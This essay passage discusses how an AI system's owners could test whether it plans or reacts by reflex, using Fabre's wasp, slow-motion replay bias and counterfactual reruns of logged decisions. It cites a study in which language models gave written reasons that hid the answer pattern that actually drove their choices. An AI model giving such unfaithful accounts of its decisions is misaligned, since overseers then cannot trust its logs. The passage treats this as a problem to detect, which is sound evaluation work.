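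The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre studied a wasp that drags a paralysed cricket to the mouth of her burrow, leaves it there while she inspects the inside, and then pulls it in. When Fabre moved the cricket slightly away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back to the entrance and went inside to look again. He did this 40 times with one wasp, and she never skipped the inspection. Philosophers, including Dennett, often use the story to show that behaviour can look purposeful and still be mindless. But the philosopher Fred Keijzer pointed out in 2013 that they usually leave out Fabre's finding that other wasps of the same kind stopped inspecting after two or three rounds. A tester who had interrupted only the first wasp would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

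The owners might switch off one of the spare servers while the defender is moving the hospital's services to them. A rigid program would keep sending data to that server, while a planner would choose another. But choosing another wouldn't show that the defender had a plan, because a good reflex could do the same if it picks a sensible next step from whatever situation it is in, much as a thermostat responds sensibly when someone opens a window.

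A better version looks for steps that make sense only because of later ones. Suppose the defender always copies a large database first, because it will need the copy in step five. One day, before it starts, its owners tell it that step five is impossible. A planner then has no reason to make the copy, but a system that has only learned that copying comes first will make it anyway.

The log of a 50-millisecond decision takes 50 seconds to replay at a thousandth of its original speed, so a person can follow it if it has few entries. An airbag's log would show a sensor reading that crossed a threshold, then a command to inflate. A planner's log should show possible responses, some estimate of what each would lead to, and a choice.

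However, slow replay can mislead people. Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse reported in 2016 that people who watched a shooting in slow motion thought the gunman had acted more deliberately than people who watched it at normal speed, partly because he seemed to have had more time to think. An operator who watches the defender at a thousandth of its speed may likewise mistake a reflex for a deliberate act.

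The text in a log can also be misleading. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave language models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models tended to choose A on new questions too, and wrote reasons that never mentioned the pattern. So a list of options in the defender's log doesn't prove that the defender used them to decide.

The owners can check a logged reason by rerunning the decision from a saved state with one thing changed. If the logged reason for sparing an address is that it belonged to an ambulance service, they can change it to an ordinary address and run the decision again. If the defender's planner used that fact, it should now block the address, unless something else counts against blocking it. If the decision stays the same, the logged reason probably didn't affect it.

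Block would presumably welcome this test, since he thought intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. It should also suit Dennett, even though Searle called him a behaviourist, because Dennett counted every internal process that others can observe as part of a system's behaviour.

The owners can also vary how long the defender has to decide. A stored response is the same after 50 milliseconds as after ten minutes, but a planner can use the extra time to compare more options, so its choices should improve, at least on hard problems. If the defender does no better with more time, it may be unable to use it, or the problem may have been too easy. If it does much better, its fastest responses don't show how much it can work out.
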